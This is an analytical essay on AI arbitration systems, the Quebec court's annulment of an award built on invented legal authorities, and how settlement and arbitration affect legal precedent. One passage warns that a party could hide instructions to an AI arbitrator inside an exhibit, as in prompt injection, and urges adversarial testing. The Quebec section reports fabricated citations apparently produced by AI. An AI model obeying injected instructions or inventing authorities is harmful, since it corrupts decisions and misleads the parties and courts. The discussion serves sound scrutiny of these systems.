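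Suppose an electrician claims $60,000 from a building contractor for extra wiring. Their contract requires written approval for extra work, and the site manager approved the wiring by email. The arbitrator wrongly decides that an email does not count as writing, so the electrician gets nothing. An American court would almost certainly let that award stand. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, a court can set aside an award for corruption or fraud, evident bias by an arbitrator, serious unfairness such as refusing to hear important evidence, or an arbitrator's use of powers the parties did not give. An ordinary mistake of law is not enough. In *Hall Street Associates v. Mattel* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the parties cannot add grounds by contract. Some lower courts also set aside awards that show "manifest disregard" of the law, but this argument seldom succeeds.

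England's Arbitration Act 1996 gives the electrician a better chance, because it allows some appeals on points of law. Unless the contractor agreed to the appeal, she would need the court's permission, and to get it she would have to show that the decision was obviously wrong, or that the question was of general public importance and the arbitrator's answer was open to serious doubt. The parties can exclude such appeals in advance, as many commercial parties do by adopting an institution's standard rules. An agreement that the arbitrator need not give reasons also excludes them.

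### The American Arbitration Association's system

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) opened its AI arbitrator to real cases in November 2025. At first it took only two-party construction disputes that could be decided on documents, without witnesses, according to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). By December 2026 it also took commercial disputes of that kind, according to the AAA's *AI Arbitrator*. Its list of eligible disputes does not include consumer or employment disputes. Both parties must agree to use the system; otherwise, they get an ordinary AAA arbitration. A contractor that wants to delay payment can therefore decline the faster process.

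The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, in Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator*, calls the system "a supervised workflow" and not a robot judge. The work passes between the AI, the parties and a human arbitrator:

| Step | Who does it | Who can correct it before the award |
|---|---|---|
| Submit arguments, evidence and legal authorities | The parties | The parties |
| Summarise the claims, exhibits and law | AI | The parties |
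| Write a case summary, a timeline and a list of key issues | AI | The arbitrator, after the parties comment |
| Summarise and analyse each key issue | AI | The arbitrator |
| Draft the award | AI | The arbitrator |
| Finalise and issue the award | The arbitrator | The arbitrator |

If the AI's summary leaves out the site manager's email, the electrician can point this out. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that parties often feel a judge or arbitrator did not understand their evidence or arguments, and that checking the summary reassures them. But the parties never see the analysis of the issues or the draft award. If the analysis mistakenly treats an email as not being in writing, or cites a case that does not exist, only the arbitrator can catch the error in time. The electrician will learn of it from the final award, when a court can do little about a legal mistake.

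The AAA could show both sides the draft for a week before the arbitrator signs it. That would expose some errors, but the side about to lose would have reason to contest each paragraph, and answering those objections would use up some of the time saved.

The AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts, according to Mondaq's *The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator*. Most awards are confidential, so few competitors could assemble such a collection. But the system learns from how AAA arbitrators have decided cases, including any mistakes they made, which probably went uncorrected because courts seldom review awards for legal error. Construction awards also prepare the system only partly for commercial cases, such as a dispute over a software licence, so it needs separate testing on those cases.

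### What the advertised savings measure

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) advertises cost savings of 35 to 45 percent and cases that finish 20 to 25 percent sooner, but it doesn't give a dollar price or the number of cases alongside these figures. *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, dated October 13, 2025, three weeks before the system opened to real cases, attributes the same 20 to 25 percent time saving to "early testing". The AAA now presents the figure as an early result. It may have held up in practice, but a year of real cases should allow a better measurement.

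Even if AI arbitration saves money, it might not reduce the number of disputes that need a decision. Cheaper arbitration narrows the settlement range, as cheaper trials do, so an AI arbitrator could replace private settlements as well as court decisions.

The AAA has also announced a Resolution Simulator that runs on the AI arbitrator. If both sides trusted its forecast, they would be more likely to settle.

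Part of the saving presumably comes from the human arbitrator spending less time on each case. *International Arbitration*, by the law firm Akin, quotes the AAA as telling the firm that "a human arbitrator remains responsible for the decision and the signed award". But an arbitrator can be responsible for a decision without reaching it independently. An arbitrator who starts from a fluent draft may look for faults in it instead of working out an answer from the evidence.

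How much this matters depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. Suppose arbitrators working alone would get 8 cases in 100 wrong, and the AI's drafts get 10 wrong. If reviewers correct 7 of those 10 and spoil none of the good drafts, 3 wrong awards remain, compared with 8 from arbitrators alone. If they correct only 1 and still spoil none, 9 remain, so the parties get slightly less accurate decisions at a lower price. The AAA could provide useful evidence by publishing how often its arbitrators change the result in a draft, and how often a second arbitrator, working without the draft, agrees with the final award.

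### Testing whether an AI decides well

Wolters Kluwer's *AI can now resolve commercial disputes* describes a test of an experimental service called Claudius ADR. Its developer gave a language model the files of 12 anonymised disputes. The model estimated the possible trial outcomes and their probabilities, calculated an expected value and proposed a settlement. Every proposal was within 10 percent of the sum the parties had agreed on. These results are impressive but weak evidence, because the developer tested its own service informally.

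The model did not know those sums, but the developer had carefully adjusted the prompts before getting this result, and prompts tuned on 12 disputes may do much worse on new ones. The test also measured how well the model predicts settlements, which is different from deciding a case. If the electrician has an even chance of winning $60,000 or nothing, $30,000 may be an excellent prediction of the settlement, but an arbitrator who has to decide whether an email counts as writing cannot choose the midpoint.

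A controlled test would use new files with the original outcomes removed. To check consistency, researchers could submit each file several times, changing the parties' names and the order of their arguments. To check accuracy, they could ask several experienced arbitrators to decide the same files independently. Arbitrators will disagree about some files, so researchers would need to compare the AI's agreement rate with the arbitrators' own. If any two arbitrators agree in 80 cases out of 100, an AI that agrees with each of them in 80 performs about as well as they do on that measure. The AI and the arbitrators could still all make the same legal mistake, so lawyers would also need to examine their reasons.

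Consistency is harmful when the system is wrong, because a widely used AI that misunderstands email could repeat the mistake in all its cases, while a human arbitrator's misunderstanding affects only that arbitrator's cases. A repeat player with 5,000 disputes would have a good chance of noticing the mistake, and could write its documents to suit the system. A party could also hide instructions to the AI in an exhibit, similar to the prompt injection that one agent used in Vaccaro and colleagues' negotiation tournament. Tests therefore need to include parties who try to manipulate the system.

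### A design without a human arbitrator

*We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It* proposes Arbitrus.ai, a system in which an AI decides the case. Letters Blogatory's *Against whatever this is* (2025), a critique by a working arbitrator, quotes its procedure. After one side files a claim, the system has seven days to notify both parties, and they have seven days to confirm receipt. The other side then has seven days to respond, and the claimant has seven more to reply. Either side can ask the AI to end the case at this stage.

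If the case continues, the AI orders both sides to submit evidence and gives them seven days to object or ask for more. It then questions both sides at the same time, lets them review the answers, and rules within three days. The deadlines total 38 days, not counting the time to gather evidence and hold the hearing. A company with a legal department could meet them, but an individual might not, since many defendants in Utah's online system defaulted even with 14 days to respond.

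The paper also reports how the system decided a set of sample cases. In one, an employer refused to pay an employee severance, saying she had created a "toxic" workplace and exceeded her budget without permission. The Letters Blogatory critic objects that such a case has no single right answer, because two sensible decision-makers could hear the same evidence and disagree about whether her conduct was gross mismanagement. Matching one expected result therefore would not prove that the AI had judged the case correctly. This objection is convincing for vague standards but weaker for questions such as whether an invoice was paid or a deadline missed.

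Witnesses are a bigger problem. The procedure allows the parties to cross-examine them, but the paper concedes that refereeing cross-examination would need separate future technology. The critic does not see how anything but a human could decide which of two conflicting witnesses to believe. People are not especially good at spotting lies either, so researchers would have to compare them with AI. The AAA avoids the question by accepting only cases the parties are willing to have decided on documents alone.

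The critic would let two well-informed businesses use Arbitrus.ai, just as they could agree to flip a coin. The main objection concerns consumers, who accept arbitration clauses they cannot negotiate, and the paper offers no solution. It describes arbitration as largely designed to make consumers lose, and says that with Arbitrus.ai "you just lose faster and more transparently".

The critic also disputes that description of arbitration, and blames contract terms that limit what consumers can recover, which a court would enforce too. But the critic takes consumer cases at reduced rates as a kind of public service, and has little to fear from losing a company's business. A firm that sells AI decisions would have more to fear if most of its income came from companies that named it in their contracts. Landes and Posner expected private judges to stay impartial because either side could refuse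 to appear before a judge it distrusted, but a consumer already bound by an arbitration clause can no longer refuse.

### The Quebec award with invented authorities

In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court set aside an arbitral award in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec*. This was the first publicly reported case of a court annulling an award over AI-generated reasoning, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026). Unlike the AAA's customers, the parties had not agreed to any use of AI.

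Osman, a company that runs a residential care centre, wanted about C$1.2 million from a public health authority for a period when it had received no payment. Its contract gave it 90 days to submit a disagreement in writing. The authority confirmed its refusal in November 2021, but the association representing Osman did not send the formal notice until August 2024. The parties chose an arbitrator from a list of ten names. After a half-day hearing in July 2025, the arbitrator dismissed the claim because the notice was late.

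Osman and the association asked the court to annul the award. They first argued that the 90-day limit unlawfully shortened the three years Quebec law allows for suing over a contract. The judge rejected this, because a court reviewing an award cannot reconsider the merits, and even a legally doubtful decision normally stands. The judge added that an appeal court had upheld a similar clause requiring notice within 120 days.

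Their other argument succeeded. Every legal source the arbitrator cited to support his own reasoning was fictitious. He had cited an article that nobody could find, three court decisions whose reference numbers led to unrelated cases, and an arbitration award that did not exist. The health authority argued that the court needed expert evidence to conclude that he had used AI. The judge disagreed because a civil claim needs proof only on the balance of probabilities. He found that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and failed to check the result.

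Quebec law allows annulment of an award when the arbitrator does not follow the agreed procedure. The judge reasoned that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that person's decision. Writing the reasons is part of deciding, because it can reveal that a first impression was wrong. An arbitrator must also keep deliberations secret, and people need to trust the process. Arbitrators may use research assistants, clerks and reliable AI tools, but they must keep control of the decision. A breach justifies annulment only if it is significant, so the judge considered how far this one damaged the integrity of the process and affected the award. The invented authorities were central, so checking them might have changed the arbitrator's mind.

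The invented citations are strong evidence that the arbitrator did not check his sources, but weaker evidence that AI chose the result, since he could have decided for himself and then asked a chatbot for supporting cases. He could also have reached the same result with real authorities, such as the appeal court's ruling on the 120-day notice, although another arbitrator had apparently decided the same issue differently. The award was overturned because of how he produced it, even though its result was defensible. Oddly, a court would probably have left in place a worse decision that he had reasoned out himself, because courts protect the agreed procedure and leave the law to the arbitrator.

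The parties had to choose a new arbitrator more than eight months after the first award and over four years after the dispute began. They lost much more time than the hours of work AI may have saved the first arbitrator.

### What the Quebec decision leaves open

The Quebec Superior Court did not hold that every false citation or use of AI invalidates an award. A minor use, or an error on a less important point, might make no difference. The court also did not have to decide how to detect an arbitrator's overreliance on AI when all the citations are real, a question Simson (2026) raises in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*. A tool that retrieved only genuine cases would have prevented the false citations that exposed this arbitrator, even if he had done no more thinking himself.

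The judge also did not consider parties who agree to let an AI decide. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* suggests that they would have very few grounds for seeking to annul the award, because they had chosen that procedure. The AAA's customers agree to something in between, an AI draft that a human arbitrator reviews. If the arbitrator signed the draft without reading it, the losing party could argue that the arbitrator had not followed the agreed procedure. But it would struggle to prove this, because it never sees the draft.

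Courts elsewhere may find the Quebec reasoning useful. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* points out that the ground for annulment closely matches one in the New York Convention, under which courts enforce foreign awards, and one in a United Nations model law that many countries have adopted. Most courts applying the Convention require a substantial defect or a link between the defect and the outcome. An American court would have to fit the same complaint into the Federal Arbitration Act, perhaps by finding that an arbitrator who delegated the decision had exceeded the powers the parties gave. More of these cases are likely, since Law360's *3 Int'l Arbitration Trends To Watch* (2026) reports that practitioners link AI to an increase in challenges to awards.

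### Rules for arbitrators who use AI

The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators, a professional body, has issued a guideline advising arbitrators not to give up their decision-making powers to AI. Its more detailed advice, quoted in Arbitration Matters, is to avoid delegating legal analysis, research or the application of law to facts if this could influence a decision. The AAA describes its system as one that "analyzes evidence, applies law, and drafts a proposed award". Read literally, the guideline advises against much of what the AAA sells. The system can be reconciled with the guideline if the parties' informed consent is enough, but the guideline is not binding.

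India's Supreme Court has published a stricter and more detailed proposal for courts, a draft dated June 3, 2026 with 57 regulations that would keep AI "strictly subservient to human judgment". Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom* argues against copying it wholesale into arbitration. A court controls its own judges, staff and software, while an arbitration involves lawyers, arbitrators and an institution that use AI for different purposes. The Indian draft contains little on lawyers' use of AI beyond a duty to disclose AI-generated evidence. The same article reports that a court in Abu Dhabi ordered a law firm to pay AED 282,508 (about $77,000) for wasting the other side's time with invented legal authorities. In a confidential arbitration, the public might never learn of such an error.

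The article also cites a 2025 survey by the law firm White & Case, in which 77 percent of respondents were comfortable with AI helping to calculate damages, costs and interest. Fewer, 66 percent, supported using it to summarise the parties' submissions. The AAA's system relies on such summaries from the start, although it lets the parties correct them. *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (Saint-Arnaud, 2026) reports that Quebec's courts adopted guidelines in September 2026 that bar judges from replacing their own reasoning with generative AI.

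The European Union's AI Act sets legal requirements rather than guidance. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to help a judge interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. The same applies to similar systems for alternative dispute resolution when the outcome has legal effects for the parties, as a binding award does. A tool that only schedules hearings would normally fall outside this category. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical records and design for human oversight, and the systems must automatically log their operation. These logs could help answer Simson's question about detecting overreliance, if the parties or a court could access them.

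These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for this kind of system. For AI built into certain regulated products, they apply from August 2, 2028.

### Mass arbitration and the price of a decision

American companies have often paired arbitration clauses with a ban on class actions, a practice the Supreme Court largely upheld in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011). A customer who has lost $100 must bring her own case, which is rarely worth the effort. Claimants' lawyers have responded with mass arbitration, in which they sign up thousands of customers and file a separate claim for each. Under many consumer arbitration rules, the company has to pay most of the fees.

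Suppose 20,000 customers each claim $100 and have a 60 percent chance of winning. The company would expect to pay $1.2 million in awards. If it also owes $1,500 in fees per case, arbitrating them all would cost another $30 million. It would therefore pay up to $31.2 million to settle, or $1,560 per customer. Because most of that amount is fees, even customers with weak claims would have a lot of bargaining power.

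AI could strengthen the claimants' position by helping their lawyers find customers and prepare thousands of individual demands. An AI arbitrator would weaken their position if it reduced the company's fees. With a fee of $150 per case, the company would owe $3 million in fees and expect to pay $1.2 million in awards, so the most it would pay to settle would fall to $4.2 million, or $210 per customer.

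| | Ordinary arbitration | AI arbitration |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fees per case | $1,500 | $150 |
| Total fees | $30 million | $3 million |
| Expected awards | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| Most the company would pay to settle | $31.2 million | $4.2 million |

Mass arbitration gives companies a reason to want AI arbitrators. Its fees had made banning class actions risky for them, and cheap decisions would make it safer again. Companies could also drop the arbitration clause and accept class actions, or choose a provider that charges lower fees for large groups of claims. The AAA's AI arbitrator does not currently take consumer cases, so it does not offer companies this saving.

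Lower fees could have some benefits for customers. If the AI decided accurately and filing took ten minutes, people with sound claims could get their $100 without a lawyer taking a share. But if the same system decided all 20,000 cases, one error about a contract term could defeat every claim that relied on that term. The stakes would resemble those of a class action, but customers would have no open hearing or ordinary right of appeal, and the awards would not normally guide later courts.

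### Making a fast decision less final

The case for an AI arbitrator is strongest when both sides choose it after the dispute has begun, the documents contain all the evidence, and either side could afford a mistaken decision. Two firms arguing over a $20,000 invoice may reasonably prefer a decision next month to a slightly better one next year. An employee who accepted an arbitration clause on her first day and may lose a year's pay is much less able to accept that trade.

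The developer of Claudius ADR suggests having AI make temporarily binding decisions, a kind already used in the construction industry. The contractor would have to pay the electrician now so that work could continue, but a court or arbitrator could later reverse the decision. This could keep much of the speed of AI arbitration while reducing the harm from mistakes. If few parties reopened their cases, most would still save money, and the reopened cases would provide some evidence of how often the AI was wrong.

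Consumer contracts could use a one-sided version, in which an AI decision binds the company only if the customer accepts it, and a customer who rejects it can still go to court. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service already works this way with human decision-makers. Companies would have less reason to pay for such a system than for one that issues final awards, so a legislature or regulator would probably have to require it.

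## How lawsuits make precedent and what settlement withholds

A customer who accepts an ombudsman's decision may get her money back, but no court rules on the contract term she complained about. Other customers lose something only if her case would have produced a rule they could use, and most lawsuits produce no such rule, even when a judge decides them.

### How a dispute becomes a precedent

The tenant and her landlord disagree about a fact, whether the carpet was already stained when she moved in. They may also disagree about the law. If nobody can prove when the stain appeared, does the landlord have to show that she caused it, or does she have to show that she didn't? Only an answer to the legal question would help other tenants and landlords.

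To get the legal answer, the tenant has to file a claim and the landlord has to defend it. One of them has to raise the question of who must prove what, and the judge has to need an answer to decide the case. The loser then has to appeal, the appeal court has to publish its reasons, and later judges have to cite them. If the parties settle at any point before the appeal court rules, the question stays open. It also stays open if the case reaches judgment but the first judge decides it by believing the tenant's photographs.

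A single published decision establishes a narrow rule. Landes and Posner (1976), in *Legal Precedent*, define that rule as the minimum needed to explain the result, regardless of any broader statements the judges made. A ruling about a deposit withheld for a stained carpet might not cover one withheld for a broken oven. Judges usually arrive at a general rule about deposits through a series of decisions on slightly different facts.

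Very few cases contribute to such a series. About 0.4 percent of US federal civil cases reach trial. Landes and Posner estimated that the federal appeals courts wrote about 80,000 opinions between 1949 and 1973, or roughly 3,200 a year, nearly two-fifths of them in criminal cases. Some opinions add little law, such as those that decide only whether the evidence was strong enough. The appeals courts now designate most of their decisions non-precedential. Landes and Posner thought settlements and trials about facts contributed so little to precedent that they left both out of their model.

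AI agents could therefore take many disputes out of court without affecting precedent. Suppose a state has 10,000 deposit disputes a year, and one of them leads to an appeal ruling that sets a new legal rule. Agents could settle 5,000 disputes that would have been decided on photographs and receipts without affecting that ruling, but if they also settled the one that would have been appealed, the state would get no new rule that year.

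### A stock that wears out

Landes and Posner treat precedents as a kind of capital, like a factory's machines. A precedent doesn't wear out physically, but it becomes less useful as the world changes. A ruling on a collision between two horse-drawn wagons lost much of its value when people began to drive cars. New decisions replace the old ones, so the size of the stock depends on both:

S(t+1) = (1 − d)·S(t) + n

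S is the number of precedents still in use, d is the share that loses its usefulness each year, and n is the number added each year. Suppose d is 5 percent and courts add 100 precedents a year. The stock holds steady at 2,000, because 100 drop out each year and 100 replace them. If private settlements cut the new precedents to 50 a year, the stock falls to about 1,600 after ten years and eventually approaches 1,000. Because the decline is slow, a country could lose half its new precedents for several years before many people noticed.

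The 5 percent is close to what Landes and Posner measured. They took the citations in 658 appeals-court decisions from 1974 and 1975, counted how many went to opinions from each past year, and divided each count by the number of opinions courts wrote that year. Suppose courts wrote 1,000 opinions ten years ago and 1,000 twenty years ago, and judges now cite the newer group 300 times and the older group 180 times. Citations per opinion have fallen by 40 percent over ten years of age, or about 5 percent a year. Landes and Posner's estimates were mostly between 2 and 7 percent. Supreme Court precedents generally lasted longer than those of other courts, which they attribute to the breadth of the Supreme Court's precedents. A general principle of accident law stays useful for longer than a ruling that railways must post flagmen at certain crossings.

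A later study, *The Citation and Depreciation of US Supreme Court Precedent*, suggests a faster decline. It finds that between a Supreme Court decision's first and twentieth years, citations to it fall by about 81 percent at that court and 85 percent at the appeals courts, or 8 to 10 percent a year if the decline is steady. The two studies define depreciation differently, so their figures are not strictly comparable. But if the true rate is around 9 percent, halving the number of new decisions would shrink the stock by about 30 percent in ten years instead of 20 percent.

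The equation counts every precedent equally, although one broad ruling can be worth more than fifty narrow ones. It also assumes a steady rate of loss, but a new statute can make a whole line of cases obsolete at once. Citation counts miss any precedent so clear that nobody litigates the point again, though Landes and Posner think such precedents are rare. Landes and Posner also assume that each additional precedent is worth less than the one before, so losing half of all precedents would destroy less than half their total value.

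### Why private parties buy too few rules

Suppose a clear rule on who must prove the cause of a stain would save a city's tenants and landlords $200,000 a year in disputes. One tenant could seek that rule on appeal, but the appeal would cost her $15,000 and she has only $900 at stake, so she settles for $580. This is obviously the right choice for her, since almost all of the saving would have gone to other people.

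Landes and Posner point out that a litigant whose lawsuit produces a famous precedent earns nothing when later courts rely on it, unlike a composer, who earns a royalty each time a radio station plays the song. For most litigants, the precedent is a worthless by-product of resolving their own dispute. A railway that expects hundreds of similar accident claims does care about the rule, but it wants one that favours railways.

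Shavell (1997), in *The Fundamental Divergence Between the Private and the Social Motive*, argues more generally that people deciding whether to sue or settle ignore the costs and benefits to others, so there can be too much litigation or too little. Both problems can occur in the same court. A city might hold 1,000 hearings a year about individual carpets, at considerable public expense, and still have no ruling on who must prove what. More lawsuits would help only if some of them raised that legal question.

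### Which disputes reach judgment

Parties tend to settle clear cases and take close ones to trial. The economists George Priest and Benjamin Klein set out the best-known model of this in 1984, and *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) reviews how well it has held up.

Suppose a customer slips on a spill, and the law makes the shop liable if the spill had been there for at least 30 minutes. Both sides know the rule, but each has only a rough estimate of how long the spill was there. If the customer estimates 30 minutes, she gives herself a 50 percent chance of winning. If the shop's estimate is one standard deviation (a measure of the typical error) lower, the shop gives her a 16 percent chance. On a $100,000 claim, they disagree by $34,000 about what the case is worth. That is more than the $30,000 a trial would cost them combined, so they go to court.

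Suppose the customer's estimate is two standard deviations below the limit, and the shop's is again one lower than hers. She puts her chance of winning at about 2 percent, and the shop puts it at almost zero. They disagree about the spill as much as before, but their valuations of the case differ by only about $2,000, so they settle or she gives up.

Priest and Klein also predicted that as both sides' estimates improve, claimants' success rate at trial will approach 50 percent. Klerman and Lee find only modest support for this, and most other models of litigation do not predict it. Nearly all the models do support the more basic claim that cases at trial are not a random sample of disputes, as does a large body of evidence. Anyone who studies only judgments therefore sees an unusual group of deposit disputes.

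In this model the parties argue only about facts, so a close case need not produce a precedent. The same reasoning should apply when they disagree about an unclear rule, and a trial is then much more useful to other people. But it matters a great deal which party has more to lose from the ruling.

Suppose a policyholder claims $10,000 under a clause that appears in thousands of an insurer's policies. A trial would cost each side $1,500. Losing would cost the insurer $30,000 in all, because other policyholders would bring the same claim. The policyholder thinks she has a 90 percent chance of winning, and the insurer thinks she has a 50 percent chance. She would accept as little as $7,500. If only her claim were at stake, the insurer would pay no more than $6,500, and they would go to trial. Because of the other policyholders, it will pay up to $16,500, so they settle.

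A second policyholder has a weaker claim under the same clause. He thinks he has a 70 percent chance of winning and wants at least $5,500. The insurer puts his chance at 10 percent and will pay at most $4,500, even taking later claims into account, so the case goes to trial. The insurer probably wins, and the published law on the clause then comes from the weaker claim. Priest and Klein predicted that the side with more at stake would win more than half the time at trial, and Klerman and Lee report that evidence partly confirms this.

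The car manufacturers in Galanter's account had lawyers read the files to choose their cases. An insurer could do much the same with AI agents, checking every demand letter for a legal argument that threatens a clause common to many of its policies and making a generous offer within the hour. The policyholder's agent has no reason to turn down $12,000 for a $10,000 claim. If it owes her a duty of loyalty, it should recommend the offer. Better agents could therefore get individuals more money while making it easier for companies to keep strong cases away from judges.

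### Whether cheaper lawsuits would speed up the law

An older theory holds that litigation improves the law even if judges do nothing to help. Priest and another economist, Paul Rubin, proposed versions of it in 1977, and Thompson bases his predictions about AI on it. Suppose a rule makes a railway spend $100,000 a year to prevent crop fires that farmers could prevent for $30,000. The rule is inefficient because it puts the burden on the side that must spend more to prevent the harm. The railway would save $100,000 a year by overturning it, but if the rule were reversed, the farmers would save only $30,000 a year by changing it back. People therefore challenge inefficient rules in court more often than efficient ones, and each challenge is a chance to replace the rule.

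Suppose courts reconsider 20 percent of bad rules and 5 percent of good rules each year, and decide each case by tossing a coin. Then 10 percent of bad rules become good each year, while 2.5 percent of good rules become bad. In the long run, 80 percent of the rules will be good, even though the judges made no effort to choose good ones.

Thompson expects AI to speed this up in tort law, where there is usually no contract, so only his litigation effect applies. In the example, doubling both rates of challenge leaves the long-run share at 80 percent but gets the law there about twice as fast. He expects the most change in areas such as environmental torts, if suing there has been expensive and the rules are especially inefficient. In *Hyperlaw*, he suggests the law might adjust to driverless cars in a decade or less, compared with the decades it took to adjust to railways and assembly lines.

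But the theory depends on bad rules attracting most of the challenges, and cheaper litigation could weaken that pattern, because the high cost of a lawsuit keeps out people with little to gain. If AI raised the annual rate of challenges from 20 to 40 percent for bad rules and from 5 to 20 percent for good ones, the law would change faster, but the long-run share of good rules would fall from 80 to 67 percent.

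*Legal Change and the Social Value of Lawsuits* concludes that the eventual mix of rules depends on judges' bias and precedent as well as selective litigation, and is not necessarily efficient. In the first version of the example, if judges picked the bad rule 80 percent of the time, only half the rules would end up good. Their bias alone would leave only 20 percent good, so selective litigation helps, as Priest argued, but it doesn't guarantee good law.

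Thompson's other assumptions also favour his conclusion. He treats settlement as free, so in his model cheaper bargaining cannot offset the effect of cheaper trials. He assumes that frivolous suits never reach trial because the claimant drops out once the defendant pays for a defence, which is less certain if AI makes continuing nearly free. He mentions only in a note that AI might predict verdicts, although many of the extra cases he expects to reach trial would settle if both sides trusted the forecast.

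The weakest step in Thompson's argument is the claim that more trials produce more legal change. If ten times as many people sue over spills and every case depends on how long the spill was there, the law of negligence doesn't change. The growth in self-represented federal lawsuits has so far produced many more dismissals. A dismissal applies the law, but later litigants learn very little from the thousandth dismissal of a complaint for leaving out essential facts. Thompson's prediction is plausible for new technologies, where the legal questions are open, and less so for ordinary accidents.

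Faster change would also have drawbacks, as Thompson acknowledges. Investors may hold back if they cannot tell which rules will govern a project in five years. Some litigants may present contract disputes as torts to benefit from the faster-moving law. People who want stability may use contracts to avoid the courts altogether, and courts would then not rule on the legal questions their disputes raise.

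### Would uncertainty bring the lawsuits back?

Landes and Posner argue that a shortage of precedent tends to correct itself. When the law is unclear, the sides are more likely to disagree about who would win, so more disputes go to court. These lawsuits produce new precedents, which make the law clearer, and litigation falls again. A vague new statute usually starts such a cycle. In their view, this cycle explains how English and American courts have been able to rely for almost a thousand years on litigants who received nothing for making law.

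The argument works well for a temporary shortage, but less well if settlement permanently reduces the supply. Suppose again that new decisions fall from 100 to 50 a year, but every 100 precedents missing from the original stock of 2,000 now provoke lawsuits that produce five more decisions a year. The figures remain illustrative:

| Precedents still in use | At the start | After 10 years | After 20 years | Long run |
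|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 new decisions a year | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 50 a year, with extra lawsuits from uncertainty | 2,000 | 1,674 | 1,561 | 1,500 |
| 50 a year, no extra lawsuits | 2,000 | 1,599 | 1,358 | 1,000 |
| No new decisions | 2,000 | 1,197 | 717 | 0 |

The extra lawsuits offset half the loss of precedents. They cannot offset all of it, because they occur only while precedents are missing. If the stock of precedents returned to 2,000, the extra lawsuits would stop and the stock would start to fall again. The gap would be smaller if missing precedents prompted more lawsuits, but nobody has measured how strong this effect is.

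Litigation also requires the parties to disagree about the likely outcome. If both sides think an open legal question has a 50 percent chance of going either way, they can easily settle at the midpoint. Legal uncertainty often used to produce such disagreement because each side consulted its own lawyer. If both consult similar AI systems and get the same answer, the uncertainty may remain but no longer lead to a lawsuit.

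Some parties also have no way to respond. A customer bound by an arbitration clause generally cannot take an unclear question to court, and a company that fears the answer can pay other claimants to stay out of court. Landes and Posner saw part of this problem when they noted that private arbitration costs the parties less because it does not produce precedents, and that it can draw publicly useful cases away from the courts.

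### Forecasts trained on old decisions

AI forecasts could hide a shortage of precedent. A plumber's AI agent might agree to pay a homeowner $4,000 although he limited it to $3,200. Courts have decided many cases about human agents who exceeded their authority but hardly any about software. A forecasting system trained on the older cases might give the homeowner a 70 percent chance of holding the plumber to the deal. If both sides trust that figure, they settle. Even 1,000 similar settlements would produce no ruling on AI agents, so the forecast would still rest on the older cases and no court would have tested it.

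Landes and Posner imagined a judge who ignores how much authority past opinions still have, and so cites each year's opinions in proportion to their number, regardless of age. A system that gives every decision in its training data equal weight makes the same mistake. If precedents lose 5 percent of their value a year, a twenty-year-old decision should count for a little over a third as much as a new one. A developer can adjust for this, but needs recent decisions to estimate the right rate, and these become scarcer as more disputes settle.

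The training data are also unrepresentative. A system trained on judgments learns from disputes that failed to settle and is then applied to ordinary ones. If insurers have paid to settle the strongest claims under a clause, most of the remaining judgments on that clause will be losses for policyholders, and the system will rate the next policyholder's claim as weak. She will then accept less, and the insurer will no longer have to pay extra to keep her out of court.

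The same technology could help correct the problem if it reported its uncertainty accurately. A better system would show the plumber that it found no close precedent and that its 70 percent estimate depends on an analogy. It could also detect that the question had come up in 1,000 negotiations, which no single lawyer would know. A court or public agency could use that information to find the legal questions that most need answers.

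Better access to existing precedents would also be a gain, since a precedent that only lawyers could find becomes useful to every tenant with a chatbot. On Landes and Posner's reasoning, though, this strengthens the case for making more precedents. They argue that the best size for the stock of precedents grows with the number of people who use it, because one ruling can serve any number of them. If millions of agents look up the rule on stained carpets, a missing or outdated rule does more damage than it did when only a few hundred lawyers looked it up.

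The decay would probably be hidden if companies sell forecasts mainly as a way to close deals. To check for it, researchers could test a system each year on new judgments and separately report its accuracy on questions with few recent precedents. Falling accuracy on those questions would be a useful warning, though the test would not show how judges would have decided the cases that settled.

### What happens when a field moves to arbitration

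American arbitration clauses are the closest existing example of disputes leaving the courts on a large scale. In *The Day Doctrine Died*, Gilles (2016) argues that whole categories of disputes are moving into private arbitration, which produces no public decisions or precedent. Gilles expects judge-made law to stop developing in consumer law, employment law and much of antitrust, which governs competition between companies.

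The argument starts from a thought experiment, which Allan Erbsen summarises in a review for Jotwell, a website where law professors recommend articles. Suppose every case in one field went to arbitrators, who had to apply the judge-made rules but never published detailed reasons. They would keep applying the old rules, but their decisions would no longer change them. Gilles compares this to the moment the music stops in musical chairs, because the law would stay as it was, including any mistakes the courts had not yet corrected.

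Gilles then looked at recent decisions in antitrust, consumer protection and employment discrimination. In many of them, a court had changed or refined the law in a dispute between parties who had a contract. If those contracts had contained enforceable arbitration clauses, the courts would never have written the opinions. This is good evidence that arbitration can keep important cases out of court, but it doesn't establish that the law would have stayed the same, because another case might have raised the same question a few years later.

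Landes and Posner's estimates suggest that some of these fields need new decisions more than most. For precedents from courts other than the Supreme Court, they imply the following if new decisions stopped completely:

| Field | Estimated loss per year | Years until half the stock is gone |
|---|---:|---:|
| Common law, such as torts and contracts | 4.2% | 16 |
| Labor | 11.8% | 5.5 |
| Antitrust | 14.2% | 4.5 |
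| Civil rights | 33.1% | 1.7 |

The higher figures are unreliable. The antitrust estimate comes from only 12 decisions, and civil rights law was changing unusually fast in the early 1970s. The categories also only roughly match Gilles's. Still, a field of law that depends on brief statutes and frequent reinterpretation probably suffers sooner from a lack of new precedent than one with centuries of settled rules.

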